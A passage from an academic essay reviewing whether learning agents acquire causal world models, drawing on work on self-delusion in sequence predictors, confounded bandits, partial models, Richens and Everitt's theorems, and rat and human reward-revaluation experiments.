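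Yet the two shops differ in how much a program could earn by consulting the manager. Profit in the first shop is stock ⊕ decision ⊕ e ⊕ p, where p is a price factor that equals 1 with probability 0.1. The manager's decision reveals the value of e. A program that asked the manager for a decision each day and then did the opposite would earn 0.9 in the first shop but only about 0.76 in the second. The program's transition model is accurate in both shops but can't be used to tell whether the manager is worth asking.

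A defender of the first view can answer that defining the environment more richly does not by itself require more of the learner. The program's model correctly gives the effects of the program's own actions in the situations it can tell apart, which is all that the modest reading requires. If the program were allowed to consult the manager, it could treat the manager's answer as one more observation and learn how useful such answers are.

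That seems right, but the transition model still leaves out much of what the functions contain. Suppose the program left an empty shelf alone and made a profit. The functions imply that restocking would have earned nothing that day. The program's table gives only the estimate it would have made beforehand, 0.18. Schulte and Poupart accept this limit, since their result does not cover hindsight counterfactuals.

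### A predictor that counts its own choices as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict each item in a record from the items before it. If the record alternates between an expert's actions and the observations that followed, one can easily turn the predictor into an agent by having it carry out whatever action it predicts the expert would take. Ortega and colleagues show how this can go wrong.

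In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's records therefore learns that a prize follows either choice with probability 1, and it predicts perfectly as long as the expert chooses.

Then the model has to choose. It has no information about the boxes, so it picks each with probability 1/2. But once its choice is in the record, the model processes it as it would process the expert's. Opening box 1 becomes conclusive evidence that the prize is in box 1, and the model predicts a prize with certainty. The true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, so that the action says nothing about where the prize was beforehand:

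P(prize|do(a)) = Σ P(location) × P(prize|location, a) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over the two possible locations.

This remedy requires knowing the causal order. In a different game, a host might wait until the player has picked a box and then always put the prize there. The records would look the same, but in this game picking a box would guarantee a prize. Perfectly predicting the records would therefore not be enough to identify which game was about to be played.

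The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model trained on this expert starts by pulling arm 3 and loses. Before the pull, arm 3 had a 0.2 chance of being the best. If the model updates on its own pull as though the expert had made it, that chance rises to 0.6, and the loss lowers it only to about 0.33, which is still higher than before the pull. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the loss, and the chance falls to about 0.08.

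We ran six simulations of 20 pulls each, in which arm 1 was the best. Two of the three runs that conditioned on past actions settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times in all. The three runs that treated actions as interventions all ended up mostly on arm 1. Six runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the results.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models are open to the same mistake. A model that has just written that cheeseburgers are on the menu may go on as if an informed person had written it. They propose a training method that avoids this. The model chooses an action, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same position, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. This method needs an expert who can respond. Once the model departs from a recorded demonstration,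 the rest of the recording is of no use because it shows what followed a different action.

Defenders of the first view can say that it doesn't cover this case, because the model learned from an expert who knew where the prize was, and so observation equivalence fails. A learner that opened boxes for itself would soon arrive at 1/2. The problem also shrinks when the agent's observations reveal the hidden facts, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. But the defenders have to give up the idea that a complete and accurate predictor can be used for planning as it is, because an agent also needs to keep track of which events in its history it produced itself. The brain may do something like this. When the motor system issues a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system. The copy helps the sensory system distinguish the body's own movements from outside events, and one hypothesis is that this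 is why people can't tickle themselves.

### A gambler who does not know what moves him

Keeping track of one's own actions is not enough if one doesn't know what caused them. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, make this point with a casino. (A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is a reinforcement learning problem in which each choice is followed at once by its reward.)

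The casino has two slot machines, and the law requires each to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. The owners discover that they can predict which machine a gambler will choose if they know both whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. The owners install sensors and set the payout rates based on the readings. The four situations in the table are equally likely.

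| Gambler | Lights | Gambler's inclination | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Steady | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 10 per cent of the time when sober and 20 per cent when drunk, so in their records each machine pays out 15 per cent of the time. State inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, so they get the average of a whole column, which is 30 per cent for each machine. The casino therefore passes the inspection.

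Neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer either machine. But a gambler who feels drawn to machine 1 must be in a situation described by the first or last row of the table, where machine 2 pays out 50 or 40 per cent of the time. That gambler would therefore win 45 per cent of the time by playing machine 2. A gambler drawn to machine 2 would likewise win 45 per cent of the time by playing machine 1.

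One can work out this figure without the table. Half of the people the inspectors send to machine 2 would have played it anyway, and they win 15 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 30 per cent, so the other half must win 45 per cent of the time. The calculation requires both the gamblers' records and the inspectors' experiment.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose that an agent should compare what it can expect from following its inclination with what it can expect from defying it. An agent inclined towards x should choose the action a with the highest value of

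E(Y_a|X = x),

where Y_a is the payout it would get from a. This is a counterfactual quantity, because it can concern a machine that the agent was not going to play. To learn it, the agent stops just before acting, notes what it was about to do, and only then makes its choice.

They tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, and measured regret as the shortfall in wins against a player who could see both the drunkenness and the lights. Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each machine as often as the evidence suggests it may be the best, had a regret of about 150, the same as random play (1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 150). When it also used the inclination as an observation, its regret fell to about 11. A causal version, which also used the gamblers' 15 per cent records as a starting point and gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better,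 had a regret of about 1.

In a second casino, machine 1 paid out more often in the gamblers' records (40 per cent against 15), but machine 2 paid out more often under random assignment (37.5 per cent against 35). The best policy was again to play the machine the gambler was not inclined to choose. The three methods had regrets of about 84, 13 and 5.

The casino shows that acting for oneself doesn't remove every confounder. The gambler chose every machine himself, yet his records show a win rate of 15 per cent on a machine where he could win 45 per cent of the time by playing it at the right times. A defender of the first view can answer with Schulte and Poupart's claim that an agent is "transparent to itself". A program computes its inclination and can store the result as part of its state. Its final choice then depends only on the stored inclination and perhaps some random exploration,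 so the lemma applies. The simulations largely support this answer, since just adding the inclination to the observations removed more than nine-tenths of the regret in the first casino.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl reply that conditioning on some variables would distort the estimates, so choosing the right ones requires understanding how the data arose. The first view's lemma can stand, but the state must sometimes include facts about the agent as well as its surroundings. This condition may often fail for people. In their later introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues cite neuroscientific research suggesting that subconscious activity influences decisions several seconds before people are aware of making them.

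### A model that leaves out what the agent saw

An agent can act for itself, see everything relevant, know exactly why it acted, and still learn a model that is wrong about the effects of its actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to a common engineering shortcut, the partial model. Predicting every image that an agent will see takes a lot of computation, so many planning programs use a model that predicts less, perhaps only the rewards that follow a series of actions. MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model, uses a partial model of this kind.

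In their example, an agent can visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met and then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away. The partial model predicts the reward from the two actions, without information about which bear the agent met.

The correct value of going to the forest and hugging whatever is there is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. But suppose the agent usually chose well in the past, hugging 90 per cent of teddy bears and 10 per cent of grizzlies. Then 90 per cent of its hugs went to teddy bears, so the model learns that visiting and hugging is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model will wrongly choose the forest, where even an agent that always treats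 each bear correctly gets only 0.5 on average.

The bear is a confounder because it influences both the agent's action and the reward, and the model has no access to it. The error grows as the agent improves, since a more skilful agent hugs fewer grizzlies and its model therefore predicts a higher reward for hugging.

Replacing the 0.85 with the interventional value of 0.25 would be causally correct but would not solve the problem, because 0.25 is the value of deciding to hug before seeing the bear. If staying at home had a value of 0.4, a planner that relied on the 0.25 would keep the agent at home, even though the forest is worth 0.5 to an agent that looks at the bear before deciding.

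As a remedy, Rezende and colleagues propose giving the model one small piece of information that lies between what the agent sees and what it does. The simplest choice is the intended action.

1. The agent's policy computes an intended action, z, from everything the agent sees.
2. The agent usually carries out z, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. Once z is known, the action itself gives no further information about the bear.
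3. The model learns how often each intention occurs and what reward follows each action given each intention. The random actions matter here, because without them the agent would never find out what happens when it intends to run but hugs.
4. To evaluate a plan, the program considers each intention, chooses the best action for it, and averages the results according to how often the intentions occur.

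The agent described above forms each intention half the time. When it intends to hug, the bear is a teddy with probability 0.9, so hugging is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. When it intends to run, the bear is a teddy with probability 0.1, so hugging is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, which is worse than the 0 from running. Following the intention in both cases is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. The agent can obtain this value, but staying home is worth 0.6, so the planner correctly keeps the agent at home.

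The method works even if the agent chooses badly. If the agent tends to hug grizzlies and run from teddy bears, its intention is still informative, and the planner learns to do the opposite, as the gambler should. If the agent acts at random, its intention is uninformative, and the planner falls back on the action that is better on average. Instead of the intention, the model could use the policy's probability for each action or the agent's whole internal state. These may carry more information, but they are hard to predict, especially the whole state.

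Rezende and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected models in several settings. Across 500 randomly generated policies in the forest, the corrected model always predicted a value that was attainable and at least as high as that of the policy that produced the data. With a choice between home and forest, a search using the uncorrected model consistently chose the forest. In a small version of Pac-Man, where both models learned from the same data, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward than planning with the corrected one. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted food at the end of about half of its simulated runs, while the uncorrected model predicted food too often. Some features of MuZero's search reduce the error caused by an uncorrected model, so the size of the error depends on the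 planner as well as the model.

The example is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's lemma, which requires the model to condition on every cause of the agent's actions. Here the model leaves out the bear, and the remedy works by meeting that requirement again. But the example refutes the simple claim that a model is causal because the agent learned it by acting. Whether a partial model gets the effects of actions right depends on what the policy observes, so a correct model can become wrong if an engineer gives the policy a new camera without changing the model.

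Rezende and colleagues also define a model as causally correct *with respect to a set of interventions* if it remains accurate after any intervention in that set. If the set contains only changes to the agent's policy, a transition model that includes everything the policy uses can be causally correct. The same model may fail if the set also includes someone else switching on the light in the timer box, and they don't claim that their correction helps with changes to the environment. Under this definition, someone who objects that a learned model only predicts has to specify which interventions make it inaccurate and why an agent in that position would need to predict their effects.

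## The view that the causal knowledge an agent needs depends on what it can do

Rezende and colleagues start with a model and ask which interventions leave it accurate. A third approach is to start with the agent's performance and ask what an agent must have learned if it can cope with every task in some set. Since 2024, several theorems have given exact answers for different sets of tasks.

The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way, as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. It is often quoted as proof of a much stronger claim, that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. But that fixed response may be the same in every state, so by that standard a heater that is always on is a model of a house that always needs heating.

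### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt's own theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision, possibly after observing some facts about its environment. The agent's payoff depends on both the decision and the environment. Regret is again how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, here measured by average payoff.

Someone then changes the environment through what Richens and Everitt call a local intervention, which sets a variable's new value by a fixed rule that depends only on its original value. Examples include switching on a light and rewiring it so that "on" and "off" are swapped. A mixture of interventions carries out one with probability q and another otherwise. More complicated rules are excluded because allowing them would mean assuming something about the causal graph, which is what the argument is meant to recover. If the light releases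 the food, for instance, a rule that sets the light according to whether food has arrived would create a causal loop.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that knows which mixture of local interventions is in force but gets no practice under it. Suppose the agent still makes the best choice under every such mixture. They prove that, for almost all environments, its choices then determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, directly or indirectly. If the agent's regret never exceeds some small δ, its choices determine an approximate model, in which errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can compute a good policy for each mixture.

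The words "almost all" exclude some finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might affect the payoff's spread but not its average, so changing that variable would never alter the best choice. The theorem also requires that the best choice depend in some way on the environment.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best choice changes. To illustrate with the timer box, suppose an animal must decide, before it can see the light, whether to go to the food tray, and the trip takes effort equal to a third of the food's value. It should go whenever the probability of food is above 1/3. An experimenter knows nothing about how the box works, but can change its parts and watch what the animal does.

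1. The experimenter turns on the light with probability q and otherwise empties the tray. If P is the probability of food when someone turns on the light, food is there with probability qP.
2. The experimenter starts at q = 1 and lowers it. The animal stops going to the tray when qP falls to 1/3, so P = 1/(3q). In the timer box this happens at q = 2/3, which gives P = 0.5. In the other box, where the light itself releases the food, it happens at about q = 0.407, which gives P = 0.82.
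3. The experimenter does the same while turning the light off. In the timer box the choice flips at 2/3 again, so the light makes no difference to the food. In the other box the animal won't go even at q = 1, and the experimenter has to fill the tray instead of emptying it to find the flip. The result is P = 0.18.
4. Turning the timer on and off by hand gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for food. Leaving the timer alone gives 0.5, so it must be on half the time.

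We can infer how the timer works from the animal's choices, even though the animal never sees the timer. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the logic as an induction. The agent has to know how the direct causes of its payoff affect that payoff, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on upstream. Anything that isn't upstream can't be inferred from its choices. For example, the animal's choices don't show that the timer controls the light, because the animal decides without seeing the light and the light doesn't affect the food. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and measured how the errors in the recovered graphs and probabilities depended on the agent's regret.

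The theorem also implies a limit on what training can achieve. Someone who has only watched the two boxes can't tell them apart. If the watcher hears that someone is about to switch the light off by hand, they should go to the tray in the timer box and stay away in the other. They will behave the same way in both, so they must do worse than the best choice in at least one. Richens and Everitt therefore distinguish having a reason to learn a causal model from being able to learn one. Training across many environments gives an agent the reason, but if its data can't determine the causal graph, it will fail under some of the changes.

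How much of this applies to real agents depends on two conditions. The first is that the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on these patients and has to work out what their symptoms now mean. A doctor who can cope with this change but not with others may know only part of the causal graph.

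The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, just as the doctor knows about the treatment. The result also applies to agents that cope without this information, because they could receive it and ignore it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that can learn only from their own experience, so any knowledge they have of the environment must be in their memory.

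The second condition, that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, is a more serious limitation for reinforcement learning. The earlier examples meet it, since the animal's trip doesn't influence whether there is food in the tray and a diagnosis doesn't alter the disease. But the theorem excludes Markov decision processes, because their actions change the state, which determines later rewards. It therefore doesn't apply to the lever learner or to reinforcement learning as researchers normally define it. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, calls the tasks the theorem does cover "a very limited set".

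### When decisions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt assumed that an agent's actions don't affect the environment, mainly to simplify their proofs, and they expected that this assumption could be dropped. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, then proved that adaptable agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions do affect the environment. "Mediation" means that a decision affects the payoff through the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, set out an algorithm and its assumptions.

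In the example, the agent is a program that controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. The agent knows the month, and it is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using water. As before, the algorithm looks for the value of q at which the agent's choice changes. It finds this value by drawing q at random many times and measuring the share of draws in which the agent makes each choice.

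The workshop paper's assumptions fall into three groups. Some concern the environment:

- The graph includes every common cause, and no causal link is invisible because its effects happen to cancel out.
- Every variable affects the payoff, and the decision affects it directly as well as through the environment.
- No decision is best whatever the environment is like.

Other requirements concern what an outsider must know before questioning the agent. This includes the list of variables, the payoff function, which variables the decision directly affects, and what else affects those variables and with what probabilities. Finally, the agent must choose optimally under every mixture of local interventions.

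Having to know the decision's direct effects is a large requirement. In the sprinkler case, an outsider must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. The outsider can then infer the rest, such as how rain depends on the month, from the program's choices. So for a single decision, the outsider can infer everything except the immediate effects of the agent's own action, which are what a transition model is supposed to contain.

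The gap closes in a Markov decision process, where an action typically affects only the next state. Ceriscioli and Mohan take two consecutive steps and treat the earlier action as another event in the environment. An outsider can then infer what the earlier action did from the agent's choices at the later step. The outsider needs to know in advance only the effects that occur within the same step as the action. The reward must still depend directly on the action, and the transition probabilities must stay the same over time.

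The remaining assumption is that the agent chooses perfectly. Both the workshop paper and a shorter one, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), list extending the result to good but imperfect agents as work in progress. The algorithm is also impractical, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. For 20 yes-or-no variables, one term in the running-time estimate is 20³ × 2⁴⁰, or about nine quadrillion steps. The algorithm can establish that the agent's choices contain the information, but nobody could use it to extract that information from an agent in a complicated environment.

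### Pursuing new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no rewards. The agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

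The agent needn't be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability P = P(s'|s,a) with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the permitted error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Even a poor agent's policy reveals a lot if the agent can attempt long enough tasks. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as it could, but its policy still determines P to within 0.1 if the bound holds for goals of depth 501. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even an excellent agent may have learned nothing about that transition.

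The method uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever leads to the red room with an unknown probability P. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent must press one of two buttons. The left button commits it to reaching the red room at most k times, and the right button commits it to more than k times. The agent can't influence how each pull turns out, so the best it can do is choose the likelier option.

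If P = 0.7, the chance of reaching the red room at most six times is 0.35, and the chance of reaching it at most seven times is 0.62. A perfect agent will press the right button for every k up to 6 and the left one from 7 upwards. An outsider who sees the choice change at 7 out of 10 can conclude that P is about 0.7. More pulls make the estimate more precise, which is why deeper goals determine the model more exactly. The agent only has to be good at n goals of this kind, not at every possible goal.

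An agent that looks only one step ahead needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals that its first action achieves or fails to achieve, even perfect choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability. To reach the red room in one step, the agent must know which lever is more likely to lead there, but it would choose the same lever whether the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. The theorem doesn't apply to the model-free lever learner either, because it has a single fixed reward.

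An agent's own habits can also reduce the causal knowledge it needs. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model that predicts the results of any actions from one that predicts only the results of the actions the agent actually takes. In their example, the environment has a hidden switch. One action resets the switch at random and another leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets an unreliable reading of the switch's position. An agent could leave the switch alone indefinitely and keep accumulating evidence about its position, so a full model of the environment has to distinguish infinitely many degrees of belief. An agent that always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice gets at most three readings between resets, which can produce no more than seven degrees of belief.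 A model with only those seven would predict that agent's experience perfectly, but would fail if the agent changed its habits.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records achieved deeper goals. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about what its policy contained. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem, where n was here the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 per cent. The environment is tiny, but the result suggests that an outsider can recover the model from an agent that is good only on average.

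### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises and can always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

An agent that tosses a coin to decide which button to press will succeed at least half as often as the best agent. An agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could therefore toss a coin every time and reveal nothing about what it knows. Cifuentes proves that any failure rate below 1/2 forces the agent to favour the better button once the two options differ enough, so its switch from one button to the other is still detectable. The estimate is less precise, however. For P = 0.5, goals of depth 51 and an optimal agent, the permitted error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

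Cifuentes also finds that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The agent chooses between reaching the red room several times in a row and missing it several times in a row. If P = 0.3, a perfect agent will prefer three misses (probability 0.34) to one hit (0.3), and one hit to four misses (0.24). Those two choices show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

The result for agents that can't see the state is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and have no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can act at random until it happens to pull the lever often enough, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. It needs to know P only to choose the button. As Cifuentes acknowledges, if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could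 be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

Goyal and Yadav get a more natural result in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* by assuming that the agent can repeatedly start over. They prove that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations, though the model needn't identify their hidden causes.

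### Why new environments require more than new goals

The 2024 theorem recovers a causal graph, while the 2025 theorem recovers a transition model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. They suppose that each state has two variables, X and Y, and that X affects Y within one time step. An agent that knows the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) can plan for any goal, but almost any set of these probabilities is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X.

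Suppose X is a light, Y is food, and each pull of a lever produces a new state. Light and food appear together with probability 0.41, neither appears with probability 0.41, and each appears alone with probability 0.09. These four probabilities are the whole transition model for the lever. An agent needs only them to calculate, for example, that getting food without light takes about 11 pulls on average.

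Both of the earlier boxes would produce these numbers, and so would a third, in which the food trips a sensor that turns on the light. Removing the bulb makes food rarer only in a box where the light releases it. To decide whether the lever is still worth pulling, an agent needs to know whether the light releases the food, and it can't learn this from its transition model.

A model that meets the modest reading of the claim is therefore enough for an agent to handle new goals. An agent needs a model that meets the stronger reading when other people or accidents can set the variables. Richens and colleagues see in this a hint of a ranking of agents' abilities like Pearl's levels, but none of these theorems shows that an agent needs hindsight counterfactuals.

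The contrast is less sharp when causes take time. If the agent recorded the state at shorter intervals, it might find that the light always comes on just before the food. It could then rule out the sensor but not the timer. Richens and colleagues grant that a transition model contains some causal information but leave open exactly how much.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, show what an agent could do with the extra knowledge. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state.) They imagine a delivery rover that learned its model in a temperate city and now works somewhere with different friction and visibility. Instead of one undivided table, its transition model is a product with one factor for each state variable:

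P(s'|s,a) = Π P(v'|a, causes of v'),

where v' stands for each variable's next value. A change in the environment alters some of the factors and leaves the others intact. The rover can keep a probability for each possible change alongside its beliefs about the hidden state, revise both as it drives, and plan with the result. With an undivided table, it would notice that its predictions were failing without knowing which part to correct.

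Even so, the rover may not be able to identify the change. Suppose a fair coin starts coming up heads three times out of four. Somebody may be turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the coin.

### Having a model and using it

In these theorems, saying that an agent has "learned" or "contains" a model means only that someone could compute the model from the agent's policy. For example, a huge printed table could list the best action for every goal and every history. Someone could extract the transition probabilities by looking up the either-or goals, but using the table involves no prediction or planning. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

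Someone who believes that such agents only predict could therefore accept every theorem, but would also have to accept a limit on training. Whoever compiled the table must have had the information it encodes, so no training method can produce a generally competent agent from data that don't determine the transition probabilities. Likewise, no method can produce an agent that copes with changed environments from data that don't determine the causal graph.

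An agent may also know more than its choices show. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it might fail at many goals and appear ignorant. To find out what the agent believes, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that it does well according to its own model, whether or not it succeeds in reality. The same procedure then recovers that model. However, this approach assumes from the start that the agent has a model, which is the point in dispute.

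Researchers also look for a causal model inside the agent. They train a probe, a small program that reads some feature of the world from a network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Li and colleagues (2022) did this with a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they altered its internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training. Richens and Everitt took this as a sign of something "much like a causal model". Other researchers have looked inside model-free networks for signs of planning.

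Richens and colleagues warn that tests of this kind may be circular. Requiring an agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its representation of the world amounts to requiring it to cope with interventions. The 2024 theorem implies that an agent that copes with interventions already has a causal model, so the test assumes what it was meant to establish.

The warning seems right when a researcher assumes the responses will be sensible and uses them to identify the model. It applies less when the responses are themselves the finding, as with the Othello network, whose predictions could have stayed the same when the board was altered but didn't. Researchers also usually choose the features in advance and train the probe to find them, which can make it unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or the combination of the two. Inferring a model from an agent's choices avoids this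 problem because it requires only the agent's goals and actions, but it doesn't show how the agent chose those actions.

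## Does adapting to a changed reward show that a learner has a model?

Psychologists inferred models from learners' choices long before anyone proved theorems about such inferences. They mostly used reward revaluation, the kind of test in which the lever learner found box 1 empty.

### Rats in mazes and at levers

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik sent hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions. Some rats found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Others never found food and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the next day these rats were making about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the layout while it was of no use to them.

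A Q-learner would have gained nothing from ten days without reward, since all its estimates would have stayed at zero. The first meal would then have raised only the estimate for the last turn before the food. But the result isn't conclusive. The rats that never found food improved slightly, so something in the maze, perhaps getting out of it, was already rewarding them. A sceptic can say that the third group had cached the right turns because of this weak reward and simply took more care once the maze contained food.

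People show latent learning too. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review, describes an experiment in which Gläscher and colleagues taught participants what each first choice led to and only then told them what the outcomes were worth. The participants chose sensibly straight away, which requires a model. The model's influence on their choices then faded quickly as they experienced the rewards.

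Outcome devaluation experiments are better evidence against the sceptic's view. In an experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981), rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, repeating this until the rats refused it. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer produced anything. Rats that refused the earned pellets pressed less than rats that refused the free ones. Both groups had been ill and neither now got pellets for pressing, so neither fact explains the difference. The rats must have stored which pellets the lever produced.

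*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers that deliver different flavours. After one flavour loses its value, a model-based animal will prefer the other lever, while a model-free animal will show no preference. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers.

Extended training can eliminate the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the sucrose they had been earning made them ill, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the sucrose.

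Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed the best-known explanation in 2005. In their account, the brain has a model-based and a model-free system, and whichever has the more certain estimate controls the choice. Early in training, the model-based system is more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. Model-free estimates become more reliable with practice, while working through a model always introduces some error, so the model-free system eventually takes control and behavior becomes habitual.

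Studies of brain damage fit the idea of two systems. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports that rats don't adjust after a reward revaluation if they have damage to the dorsomedial part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is important for learning from reward. Rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral part still adjust, even after the long training that makes other rats insensitive to the change.

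### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment yields very little data per animal because each animal is turned against its food only once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that slightly changes the value of outcomes on every trial. Each trial goes as follows.

1. The player chooses between two Tibetan characters, which we can call A and B.
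2. A second screen appears in one of two colours, say red or blue. A leads to red 70 per cent of the time and to blue 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. These probabilities never change.
3. The player chooses between two further characters on that screen and either wins money or doesn't. Each of the four second-stage characters has its own chance of paying out, which drifts slowly during the experiment.

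The revealing trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that the better option on each screen has an estimated value of 0.5, that the other is worth 0.3, and that the learning rate is 0.2. A player chooses A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, picks the better option there and wins. That option's value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A model-based player then computes

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53,

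value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57,

and switches to B, the usual way to the blue screen. A model-free player who credits the win directly to A raises A's value from 0.5 to 0.6, leaves B at 0.5 and chooses A again. After a loss on the blue screen, the model-based player would stay with A (0.47 against 0.43) and the model-free player would switch.

| Previous trial | Model-free player | Model-based player |
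|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, loss | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, loss | Switches | Repeats |

In real data these are tendencies, because players choose partly at random. A model-free player should be more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, whether the transition was common or rare. A model-based player should be more likely to repeat it after a win that followed a common transition, but less likely after a win that followed a rare one.

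Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect was weaker after rare transitions. The overall effect of winning was positive in 14 of 17 people, the effect of the transition went in the model-based direction in 10, and 7 showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid that averages model-based and model-free values, the median weight on the model-based values was 39 per cent.

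They also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values, although the standard theory predicted that it would reflect only model-free prediction errors. People whose choices were more model-based also tended to have more model-based signals there. These results count against a clean separation into two systems, but they support the finding that people made some use of the transition probabilities.

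### Strategies that imitate planning

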